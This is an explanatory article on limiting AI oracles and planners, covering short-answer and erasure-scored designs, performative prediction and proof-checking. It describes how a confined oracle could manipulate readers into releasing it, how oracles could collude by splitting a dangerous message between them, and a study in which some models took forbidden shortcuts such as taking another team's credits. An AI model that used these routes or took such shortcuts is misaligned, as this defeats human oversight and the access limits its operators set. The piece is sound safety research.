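# Constraining the outputs of AI oracles and planners

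## Why an answer or a plan can be dangerous when the AI cannot act

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only through its answers. A planner is an AI that outputs a sequence of actions for people or other systems to carry out. Researchers have studied such systems for well over a decade as a way to get useful work out of AI that nobody fully trusts. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the oracle its standard definition in *Thinking inside the box*, and found that even this narrow design presents "considerable challenges".

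Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called tool AI, citing the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it for the user to follow or discard. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the proposal as a "planning Oracle" in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives two stronger reasons to favor an AI that only answers questions. First, physical confinement blocks every escape route that requires hands or a factory. Second, people who disagree about politics and ethics could still agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, but they would not agree on which values to build into an AI that acts on its own.

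An AI that cannot act still produces text, and people act on that text. Many proposals therefore limit the output itself, from allowing only a yes or a no to penalizing any plan that would change the world too much.

A hypothetical hospital has 4,000 patients waiting for surgery. Its managers ask an AI planner how to cut the list by 30%, to 2,800, within twelve months, and staff will carry out whatever plan the managers accept. The hospital could run its operating theatres on Saturdays or send hip replacements to a clinic with spare capacity. But some bad plans would meet the target more reliably. The hospital could write to everyone on the list and remove anyone who doesn't reply within ten days. Or it could cancel follow-up appointments and equipment maintenance for a year and move the staff into theatre, which would lead to complications and equipment breakdowns in month thirteen, after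 the deadline has passed.

### Manipulation, plan-level hazard and accumulation

An oracle can do harm by manipulating its reader. Armstrong calls social engineering the most dangerous tool of a confined AI, which could offer its keepers a world without disease, exploit their rivalries, or give them a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. The evidence he cites is thin. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five conversations with people who would get $10 if they refused to let him out, and three let him out. Both sides were human and the stakes were trivial, so this shows only that argument alone can persuade some people who have been warned to expect it.

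*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a simple model in which an oracle picks one output from a list. At least one item on the list would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release carries the highest reward available. An oracle that maximizes reward therefore picks such an item, however many harmless ones the list contains. This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions; Armstrong and O'Rourke did not measure manipulation. They made the assumptions pessimistic on purpose, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. In the model, the danger arises only if the reward depends on what happens after someone reads the answer.

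That condition can hold without any drive to escape. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the case of an oracle that forecasts a stock's price one week ahead. Anyone who sees the forecast will trade on it, so the forecast moves the price. If the designers reward accuracy and leave the wording free, the oracle may well settle on a wording that makes itself come true. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks usually want the reverse, a warning that prevents what it predicts. A hospital could run into this by asking how many nurses will resign before spring. A high figure, once it reaches the staff room, is a reason to start looking for another job. (Some oracle designs remove the incentive by scoring only the answers that nobody reads.)

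A plan-level hazard is harm that follows from carrying out a plan, whatever the goals of the system that wrote it and even if no one is deceived. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth (2020) imagines asking a future language model to design a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, and its owner posts it online, but the generator is also easy to convert into a bomb. The model would have disclosed this if asked. Nobody thought to ask, and by the time someone works it out, the design has spread widely.

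A commenter objected that this is true of every tool, including knives, and that the mere possibility of accidents isn't enough to justify worry. Wentworth replied that a safety problem has one chance to go wrong if the designer handles it, but if it is left to users, it can go wrong every time someone uses the system, and sooner or later it will. The commenter accepted the point in part but expected people to keep getting better at handling dangerous technology, with AI helping them check, so that relying on human care could be fine for some time yet. They therefore disagreed about how soon relying on human care would become a problem. Limits on outputs fit Wentworth's argument, since the designer sets them once for every user.

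The remaining danger is that outputs that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe designers who trust any 5-bit message and have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The designers could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They would then read one of 1,024 possible pairs, having vetted only the 32 single messages. A single oracle poses the same problem if its reward depends on its answers to many questions, because it then has an incentive to spread a harmful message over several answers.

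At the hospital, harm could accumulate through less dramatic proposals. The planner might propose a shorter deadline for answering letters in March, moving patients who cancel to the back of the queue in June, and ending reminder calls in September. A manager could defend any of these changes, but together they would make a patient who is ill elsewhere when her letter arrives lose her place. Reviewing the proposals one at a time would not catch this. A perfectly honest planner would not help much with plan-level hazards either, since the garage generator example involved no lies.

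### Bensinger's argument that the danger lies in the plan

People disagree about how common plan-level hazards are, and Rob Bensinger takes the bleakest position in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He uses "plan" for a sequence of actions that pushes the world into some state that is very hard to reach, and he counts thoughts and text outputs as actions. In a thought experiment, he starts with every plan that anyone could write down in a formal language, weighted by length, and discards those that would fail at some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (software that runs a working copy of a human brain at high speed). He claims that if someone then drew one of the remaining plans at random and pressed a button to execute it, everyone would very probably die.

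He gives three reasons. First, a task this hard usually requires so much knowledge and technology that whoever completes it could also do many other dangerous things. Second, for nearly any goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove potential threats, which the field calls convergent instrumental strategies. Third, both kinds of step endanger humans. Our bodies, food, water and air are resources, and we are a potential threat, for instance because we could build a rival AI with a different plan.

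Bensinger locates the danger "in the task itself" because a dangerous plan need not come from a mind that hates people, or from a mind at all. If he is right, turning an AI that executes plans into one that recommends them does little to reduce the danger, because the people who follow its recommendations will carry out the plans.

An obvious defence is to read the plans before acting on them. The dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a real conversation with Wentworth, considers researchers who have made an oracle as honest and interpretable as they can and ask it for a plan to cure cancer. In Wentworth's view, most conceivable plans fail, most of those that work involve acquiring power, and most ways of acquiring power are unfriendly to human values, which take a great deal of information to specify. The researchers would have to read very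 many plans to find a good one, and recognize the bad ones on sight. Training the oracle to produce reasonable-looking plans might only make the bad ones harder to spot.

The best objection in the comments replaces "cure cancer" in the dialogue with "win a chess game against a grandmaster". Every step of the argument reads the same, yet chess programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without seizing control of anything. The commenter guessed that the argument also fails for "solve the Riemann hypothesis". It might well succeed for "take over the galaxy". So there is a threshold somewhere between these tasks, but we can't locate it from the argument. Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the physical world, which seems sensible but still doesn't quantify the threshold.

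Bensinger's argument matters more for limits on outputs when the task is more ambitious. Cutting a waiting list is well within human ability, so the example of whole-brain emulation doesn't show that most plans for it are lethal. For harder tasks, the argument implies that a useful limit has to shrink the set of available plans, and Bensinger says we need something that draws from a much narrower range, far less dangerous but still powerful enough for the job. He wants this narrowing to come from machinery inside the AI, though, and doubts that training a system to behave well on the surface will achieve it. A limit that a designer imposes from outside is a cruder way to attempt the same narrowing.

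### Turner's reply

Bensinger's "most plans" refers to plans drawn at random, but real systems do not choose plans at random. Alex Turner (2026), who wrote his doctoral thesis on why power-seeking is useful for so many goals, bases his reply on this point in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. By "AI psychology" he means anything that affects how a system computes what to do next, including its search algorithm, its habits and any goals. He first distinguishes two claims that people confuse. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals make similar actions useful, such as gaining power. Bensinger's claim, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence, is that most plans that achieve a given hard goal are dangerous.

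To count plans one needs a distribution over them. Bensinger weights plans by length and throws out the failures, and Turner's point is that this is already an assumption about how an AI comes up with plans. He writes the missing ingredient as a function *f* that takes the set of possible plans and returns one. People who place the danger in the task tacitly assume

*f*(Plans) = the plan *p* in Plans with the highest SuccessProbability(*p*).

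A different function would return something else. Suppose the best plan of any kind has a 90% chance of meeting the hospital's target, and the best plan that treats patients decently has a 70% chance (both figures are invented). A planner that only maximizes success returns the first plan. A planner with a correct safety constraint returns the second, which lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Turner calls this loss the alignment tax. Its size depends on the world, but *f* determines whether the system incurs it. If the tax is zero, any danger comes from the planner alone, and if no decent plan could ever succeed, the danger is in attempting the task.

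Turner leaves room for the claim that a system optimized hard for success will by default select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. This claim is weaker than Bensinger's, but Turner is not arguing that powerful AI is safe.

One reader thought even this conceded too little, and offered a comparison from physics. Two equal containers of gas share an open sliding door. Whoever shuts the door will not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the gas are that lopsided. That explanation holds even though a very fast device could in principle sort the particles by tracking them and opening and shutting the door. Similarly, it is not very reassuring that a planner could in principle favour safe plans, and someone has to show that the planners we actually build do so. The reader left open whether AI planning resembles the gas, and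 Turner still held that it is wrong to blame the space of plans without considering how we draw from it. I don't think they still disagree about much, and the remaining question is empirical.

There is some evidence, but it comes from agents rather than pure planners. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits without approval. Most versions of the tasks forbade the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). When the experimenters blocked the official route, the models took it in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that the stakes were critical had no effect.

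So whether a model takes the shortcut depends on the structure of the task, as Bensinger would expect, but also on the model. Two Gemini models took it in about 17% of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. In one blocked version, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits that belonged to another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, accepting what Turner calls the tax. These were short sandbox tasks, far less ambitious than Bensinger's example, so they cannot settle what would happen in a case like his.

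Turner's reply implies that designers can limit how the system selects a plan, in addition to removing plans from the set. They can change how many of the remaining plans it compares, what score it compares them on, and what its training rewards.

### What selection does to rare hazards

A planner ranks its candidate plans by a proxy score, a measurable score that only partly matches what people want. The hospital's proxy score might be the number of names on the list after twelve months. Optimization pressure is how strongly outputs are selected for a high score, whether by searching through more candidates or by training. Strong optimization pressure on a proxy score can make a bad plan almost certain to be chosen, even if few of the possible plans are bad.

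Suppose that 1% of the plans a planner generates are hazardous, and that these score higher than any safe plan, as striking patients off the list plausibly would. The planner generates *N* plans independently and returns the one with the top score. It returns a safe plan only if all *N* are safe, so the chance that it returns a hazardous one is 1 − 0.99^*N*. If a filter catches 95% of hazardous plans and passes all the safe ones, only 0.05% of the generated plans are hazardous and get through, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9995^*N*.

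| Candidates generated | Chance of a hazardous pick, no filter | With a filter that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10% | about 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | about 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

A filter that catches 95% of hazards works well with ten candidates, but it only cuts the number of hazards by a factor of 20, so a search 20 times as large brings the number back up. To hold the risk to 1%, the filter would have to catch 99.9% of hazards with 1,000 candidates and 99.99% with 10,000. These figures assume a constant catch rate, but if designers train the planner against the filter, the planner may learn to produce exactly the hazards that the filter misses.

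The harshest assumption here is that hazardous plans always score highest. If hazard and score were unrelated, the risk would stay at 1% however long the search ran. A case in between is probably more realistic, such as one where the scores of safe and hazardous plans follow bell curves of equal width, but hazardous plans score one standard deviation higher on average. The chance of picking a hazardous plan is then about one in seven with 1,000 candidates and a little under half with a million. The risk still rises with more candidates, though much more slowly, because even a modest average advantage in score makes hazardous plans more common toward the top of the ranking.

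Every constraint on an oracle or a planner should therefore be judged by whether it holds as the search gets stronger and by what useful output it blocks. For example, a rule that no plan may remove a patient from the hospital's list except after surgery stops the ten-day letter whether the planner compares ten plans or ten million, but a stronger search might find ways to keep new patients from joining the list. The rule also prevents the hospital from removing people who have died, moved away or had the operation elsewhere, who could account for hundreds of the 4,000 names.

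## Limiting an oracle to short answers or to answers scored unread

Armstrong and O'Rourke's pessimistic model assumes that there is always some output that would get the oracle released, and that the oracle has whatever persuasive skill it needs, so careful reading offers no protection. The designer can still change which outputs are available and when the oracle earns reward, and Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a design for each. A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of permitted answers. A counterfactual oracle can write at any length, but it earns reward only in the rare episodes when nobody reads its answer.

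### Choosing from a short list

The designers of a low-bandwidth oracle list its permitted answers and leave out any that might lead to its release. The most extreme list contains only yes and no, and an oracle is unlikely to manipulate anyone with either word. For a longer list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. They give no method for making this estimate, which is the weakest part of the design.

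Answer length is easiest to count in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among *n* answers carries log₂ *n* bits.

| Output | Bits | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| One of 32 plans | 5 | 32 |
| Two answers of 5 bits each | 10 | 1,024 |
| A yes or no every day for a year | 365 | about 10^110 |
| A written plan of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 24,000 | about 10^7,225 |

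A more capable oracle still has only 32 answers to choose from, so the limit holds as long as every answer on the list is harmless. But the bit count leaves out the information already in the question. If the inventor of the garage fusion generator asks whether to post the design online, a one-bit "yes" could do enormous harm.

The list defines part of the question and the reward defines the remainder. Suppose the list names companies and the designers want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. They act on the answer, wait a week, rank the companies and give the oracle a reward of

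*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies on the list and *r* is the rank of the one it picked. The best pick earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

This reward must be episodic, meaning that the designers settle it by the end of one question and ignore later events. Myopic training applies a similar idea to the steps of a longer task. Without that rule, an oracle that answers yes or no every day for a year could use all 365 bits toward a single goal, enough for about 45 characters of text. With the rule, the oracle gets no extra reward for choosing today's answer to set up tomorrow's. The year's answers still carry 365 bits, so safety now depends on the oracle pursuing only the current reward.

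The hospital's target runs for twelve months, though, so an oracle rewarded on the length of the list at the end has a year-long episode. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, and its rules forbid asking an oracle anything else before its episode ends. Under that rule the hospital gets one five-bit answer a year. The managers could settle the reward after a month and ask twelve questions a year, but that would reward whatever shortens the list within a month.

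People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so an answer can make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*. The list includes a blank answer, ∅, which stands for silence. A question qualifies if the answer with the highest expected reward is the same whether the oracle stays silent or speaks:

argmax E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax E(*R*(*o*′)).

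An oracle can probably answer "Which month will bring the most flu admissions?" without changing the outcome, because a forecast hardly affects the virus. But if it is asked "Which ward will lose the most nurses?", naming a ward could prompt nurses there to resign. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then decides the outcome instead of predicting it.

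### Two safe halves of a dangerous message

Five bits will often be too few. If the hospital has 1,024 candidate plans and numbers them in binary, its managers might ask one oracle for the first five digits and another for the last five. They would then read the two messages together, having vetted each only on its own. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation, a safe list *L* does not guarantee a safe *L* × *L*. If some pair of messages would get both oracles released, each oracle can supply its half and get a higher reward than it would for an honest answer.

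The two oracles can coordinate without a channel between them if each can work out what the other will do. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues similarly argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that two AI agents may cooperate at people's expense if both benefit, even if nobody programmed them to. Copies of one system are especially likely to do this because they share the same goals.

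Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy, the managers would run one oracle, check its five digits, reward it and switch it off before running the other. This works only if half an answer can be checked alone. Five digits of a plan's number can't be, so the managers would have to split the question differently. They could first ask one oracle which of 32 departments causes the most delay, and audit that department's records. Then they could ask another oracle which of 32 remedies suits that department best. Together the answers still pick out one of 1,024 options, but the first oracle is rewarded before the second starts, so it gains nothing from contributing half of a dangerous message.

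### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle needs no short list. With some small probability, an *erasure event* hides its answer from everyone. An automated system then records the answer, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer only afterwards. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* names these two cases reward mode and read mode. The reward is

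*R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's forecast of it, and *I*_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports what it actually expects.

One such rule is *S* = −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose either 20 or 40 nurses will resign before spring if nobody reads the forecast, with equal odds. A forecast of 20 scores 0 half the time and −400 the other half, for an average of −200, and a forecast of 40 has the same average. A forecast of 30 always scores −100. This is the best possible average because the average penalty equals the variance of *F* plus the squared distance between *o* and the expected value of *F*, and the oracle controls only that distance.

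Because of the factor *I*_E, the oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score given an erasure. The probability is a constant, so the best answer is the same whether erasures happen one time in ten or one time in a thousand. During an erasure nobody sees *o*, so *o* cannot affect *F*. The best answer is therefore *o* = E(*F* | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the forecast. The oracle gains nothing from a message that would persuade someone to release it, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

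In theory, this holds at any level of capability. But it assumes that the automated scorer is secure, because the scorer processes every erased answer and an output that corrupted the scorer could still earn a high reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a small neural network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased unread, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If investors and customers saw the forecast, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error went to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

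Company 20, for example, makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads the forecast, so the trained network forecasts 6. Publishing that forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Over all 26 companies, a perfectly trained network has a mean squared error of about 19 on its published forecasts. The experiment shows that the training signal behaves as the algebra predicts. It doesn't test whether a capable oracle would avoid manipulating its readers, because the network was far too simple to manipulate anyone.

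Learning only from erasures is slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 1,000 training episodes take about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the planning world, the model in which the oracle works out its answer, so users never lose a real answer. The quality of the answers then depends on how well that model represents a world where no one reads them.

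The automated scorer must also be able to determine the correct answer. An oracle can usefully forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. And nobody may respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's forecast, so the outcome could again depend on people reading a forecast. Two hospitals in the same town might have this problem if their oracles both forecast resignations from the same pool of nurses.

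For warnings, the unread forecast is often the one people need, since it tells them what will happen if they do nothing. Wei Dai pointed out an exception in his entry to the *Contest*. A disaster bad enough to destroy the scoring system never produces a reward, so the oracle won't predict it, and people may take the missing warning as good news.

### What a planner's customer gets

A hospital that needs a plan could have its staff write 32 of them and let a low-bandwidth oracle choose one. Wei Dai proposed the general version, in which people list courses of action, carry out the one the oracle chooses, and reward the oracle according to how judges rate the consequences. The judges need something to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a method for a similar problem, choosing which research project to fund. They would fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at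 random, and base the reward on the difference in results. The hospital could try the oracle's choice and a random plan at two similar sites, though one site would then get a plan that nobody has recommended.

The oracle will still exploit a flawed score if the list contains a plan that allows it. Suppose, as before, that 1% of candidate plans are hazardous and that hazardous plans score highest. A list of 32 then has about a 27.5% chance (1 − 0.99^32) of containing at least one hazardous plan, in which case the oracle picks one. If a reviewer catches 95% of the hazards before the list reaches the oracle, the risk falls to about 1.6%. The list stays at 32, so this risk doesn't grow with a longer search, unlike the risk from a planner that generates its own candidates.

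An oracle that only chooses among plans written by staff can't suggest anything they haven't thought of, but this may be a smaller drawback than it sounds. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, a perfect choice from 32 plans (five bits) is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a perfect choice from 1,024 (ten bits) is about 3.2 above. The second five bits add much less than the first five, although the staff have to write 992 more plans to get them.

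A low-bandwidth oracle can also look for problems in an existing plan. William_S, who shared the *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* prize for low-bandwidth questions with Wei Dai, proposed listing possible criticisms of a plan and asking the oracle which one to pursue. People spend equal time on that criticism and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its suggestion is more useful. At the hospital, the list might include "what happens to equipment after month twelve?" This seems a better use of five bits than choosing the plan itself, because a bad answer wastes some of the reviewers' time, while a good one could expose a plan-level hazard that nobody had thought to ask about.

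Wei Dai's winning question for a low-bandwidth oracle asks where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress, with map coordinates and a type of hiding place as the answer. The list of possible answers is long. Identifying a ten-metre square on the Earth's surface takes about 42 bits, and choosing among 32 types of hiding place brings the total to 47. The design therefore relies much less on the answer's length than on police using it only to search somewhere.

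The hospital can get a complete plan from a counterfactual oracle by asking it to predict what people would have written. The managers commit to having a planning team spend six weeks writing a plan without the oracle's help after any erasure. The oracle is asked to predict that text, and the automated scorer compares its prediction with the team's plan. If erasures happen one time in a hundred, the managers get a plan the same day the other 99 times. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize with questions of this kind, such as asking the oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum. The judge thought the best entries all used the oracle to speed up difficult human work.

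This also makes the search select for plans that resemble the team's, regardless of what they would do to the waiting list, so the ten-day letter should appear about as often as a human team would propose it. The oracle's plan will be no better than the team's and will contain any hazards the team would have missed. Wei Dai also noted that the program that measures similarity may be open to attack, in which case a stronger oracle may find text that scores well without resembling anything a planning team would write.

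### Rebuilding an agent one question at a time

Another of Wei Dai's entries, "Superintelligent Agents", asks a counterfactual oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next. Someone carries out the recommendation and then asks again. The committee can also recommend further queries, such as what would happen if the next action were X, for several values of X, and then what the committee would recommend after seeing all those predictions. Each answer is an honest forecast of human judgment, but the loop as a whole acts as an agent that searches over actions and carries out the best.

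Wei Dai submitted this as a way to get useful work done, but it is also an objection to treating an oracle's safety as a property of single answers. Episodic reward doesn't prevent the loop, because the people asking the questions supply the purpose that links the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the same procedure as a warning that feeding a predictor's outputs and new observations into its next query turns it into an agent.

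A contestant posting as cousin_it won $150 for finding a less obvious chain. The contestant had suggested asking the oracle to predict a message that people would write to their past selves after a week without its answer. The message could include disaster locations or scientific papers. But during that week people may be consulting another oracle that looks a week further ahead, and so on. If a hostile AI arises anywhere along the chain, it can write a message, and each oracle brings that message a week closer to the present by predicting it accurately.

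One partial fix from the discussion is for everyone to stop using oracles for *N* days whenever an oracle that looks *N* days ahead has an erasure, with insurance covering the lost business. This breaks the chain but leaves the case of a hostile AI that appears within those *N* days. One commenter observed that such an AI would also have to accept some loss in its own world to gain control of another, where the erasure never happened. This scenario is remote, but the fix would require worldwide coordination, which nobody has any obvious way to arrange.

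The most damaging objection came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and it applies to every incentive argument so far. In each, the conclusion that a trained oracle won't manipulate rests on showing that manipulation earns no reward. Christiano wanted an argument that training will find a system with the desired property. An oracle that has no interest in its readers and one that would exploit them given the chance could perform equally well in erasures, and training rewards only what happens in erasures. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, who had proposed his own counterfactual scheme in the same thread, conceded that most goal-directed systems that emerged from such training would pursue something beyond reward in erasures. The same worry applies to episodic reward.

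### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers have since developed a theory of what Armstrong and O'Rourke were trying to avoid, which they call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as making a prediction that may change reality. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the safety concern that an oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, which could also make it less pleasant.

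Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the AI announces probability *p*, the true probability becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

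Announcing 30% lowers the true figure to about 25%, and announcing 75% raises it to about 77%. Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, exactly match the true figure once announced. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and use them as their standard of honesty.

Here, a proper scoring rule leads the AI to exaggerate the danger rather than give any of the three forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, the score is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected score of 0.82, so the rule doesn't favor a quiet bank over a probable collapse. Announcing that a run is certain has the highest expected score of any forecast, 0.892, and raises the true probability of a run to 94.6%.

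Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is not the honest one, even when only one honest forecast exists. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, a designer can choose a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but this is impossible when there are more than two possible outcomes. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common. A low-bandwidth oracle that people consult openly has this problem whenever its answer influences the result, whereas a counterfactual oracle avoids it because it receives no reward for published forecasts.

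People may make a forecast come true even when the forecaster has no incentive. In an experiment from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants repeated a choice task for five rounds and saw after each round what the AI had predicted and what they had chosen. The AI followed a fixed policy, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as participants changed their behavior. An observer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the AI was improving. Participants' own estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 57.6%. The result is weak evidence about hospitals or banks because it comes from a small laboratory task.

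One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance that the hospital hits the target if it opens its theatres on Saturdays. Because the question fixes how people will respond, the forecast cannot change the outcome by changing their response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends conditional forecasts partly because some questions otherwise have no correct forecast, since announcing any forecast would lead to a different outcome.

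The oracle can still change which response people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from earlier work that fits the hospital. Suppose Saturday operating has a 50% chance of meeting the target and a second plan has a 25% chance. The managers will adopt whichever plan the oracle rates higher and score the oracle on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. If the oracle is honest, they choose Saturdays and its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that Saturdays have only a 20% chance, they choose the worse plan, whose outcome is easier to predict, and its expected score rises to −0.56. The lie goes unpenalized because nobody finds out how Saturdays would have gone.

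Hudson's solution uses two or more predictors and scores each one relative to the others. Steering the managers toward a predictable plan then raises every predictor's raw score equally, so none gains by it. Hudson proved that, with a suitable decision rule, the managers end up with the plan they would prefer if they knew the true odds. In toy experiments, this training also removed manipulative behavior that a model had already learned. The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true odds and gets no reward other than its score. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, release rewards both oracles at once, and two predictors that could arrange their release would have the same reason to collude as the two 5-bit oracles.

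### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues' proposal, Scientist AI, tries to remove the system's stake in the effects of its answers altogether. They would train the system to explain a fixed body of data rather than reward it for those effects. It weighs many theories of how the world works by their simplicity and fit to the data, and answers each question with a single probability. It keeps no memory between questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also borrows from the counterfactual oracle by letting a user ask what would happen if someone deleted the answer at once.

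Asking about a hypothetical erasure is easier than staging real ones, but if the hypothetical contradicts what the system has learned, the condition has probability zero and the answer becomes zero divided by zero. Any number would then satisfy the training objective, so hidden influences could affect the answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting such questions and running a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would be harmful.

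Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since developed the idea into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward, rank or select a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. They also separate the claim that a statement is true from the record that somebody made it, so that the predictor learns from human writing without imitating its writers' goals.

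One proposal is to handle self-fulfilling predictions outside the predictor. A published forecast counts as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate, and a separate program looks for forecasts that would remain correct after publication. In the bank example, the program would find 10%, 60% and 90%, and choose among them by a written rule that people can audit. This seems a real improvement over leaving the choice to whatever maximizes a score, though somebody still has to write the rule. If no forecast would remain correct, the program can publish the one that comes closest.

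The safety argument is closer to what Christiano had asked for, since it concerns what training is likely to produce. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as a predictor that repeatedly underestimates the risk of the steps in one harmful scheme. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most

*C*_bad × *R*_shell.

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favored some over others. *C*_bad is the most that training could multiply that share. For example, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied the share by a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell is tiny because coordinated errors are rare, and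 that *C*_bad is small because training has no signal toward harm. The inequality is a theorem, but whether it guarantees a low risk depends on these two estimates, and Bengio and colleagues have not yet specified a finished system on which to test them.

The argument also doesn't address several problems with the older designs. It covers a single predictor, so it doesn't rule out collusion between several. It excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. According to the 2025 proposal, asking for action plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, because searching for a plan likely to succeed resembles searching for a high reward.

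Someone who needs a plan would then naturally use such a predictor to judge plans from elsewhere. *AI Safety* (2026) gives it this supervisory role alongside independent checks and operational controls. The hospital could ask for the probability that a given plan will raise surgical complications within eighteen months, and reject any plan above a threshold. Even if every judgment were honest, the hospital could still approve a harmful plan if a strong planner were generating the proposals, because a long enough search will find the plans whose risks the predictor underestimates.

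## Accepting only answers that a machine can check

No amount of search can produce a valid proof of a false statement, which makes proofs an attractive output format. People write a precise statement in advance, and the AI must return a formal proof of it, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For some questions, the AI can instead return a certificate, meaning data that makes the answer easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. A small trusted program checks the proof or certificate, and in the strictest version people see only "proved" or "not proved".

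Yudkowsky reaches this design at the end of a dialogue in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, in which Alice proposes a series of safer oracles and Bob points out their flaws. Alice first suggests sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, but Bob answers that it can still manipulate whoever listens. She then suggests asking it only which of two policies is better, and he objects that a hostile AI could pick the policy that helps a future hostile AI. Finally, she proposes an oracle that proves predetermined theorems in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work, but complains that the oracle is now useless.

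An ordinary yes-or-no oracle can lie, but a proof-only oracle can't get a false statement marked "proved" if the checker is sound. It can only choose whether to give a proof. People therefore learn very little from "not proved", since the statement could be false, unprovable, too hard to prove, or true but something the oracle has a reason to hide.

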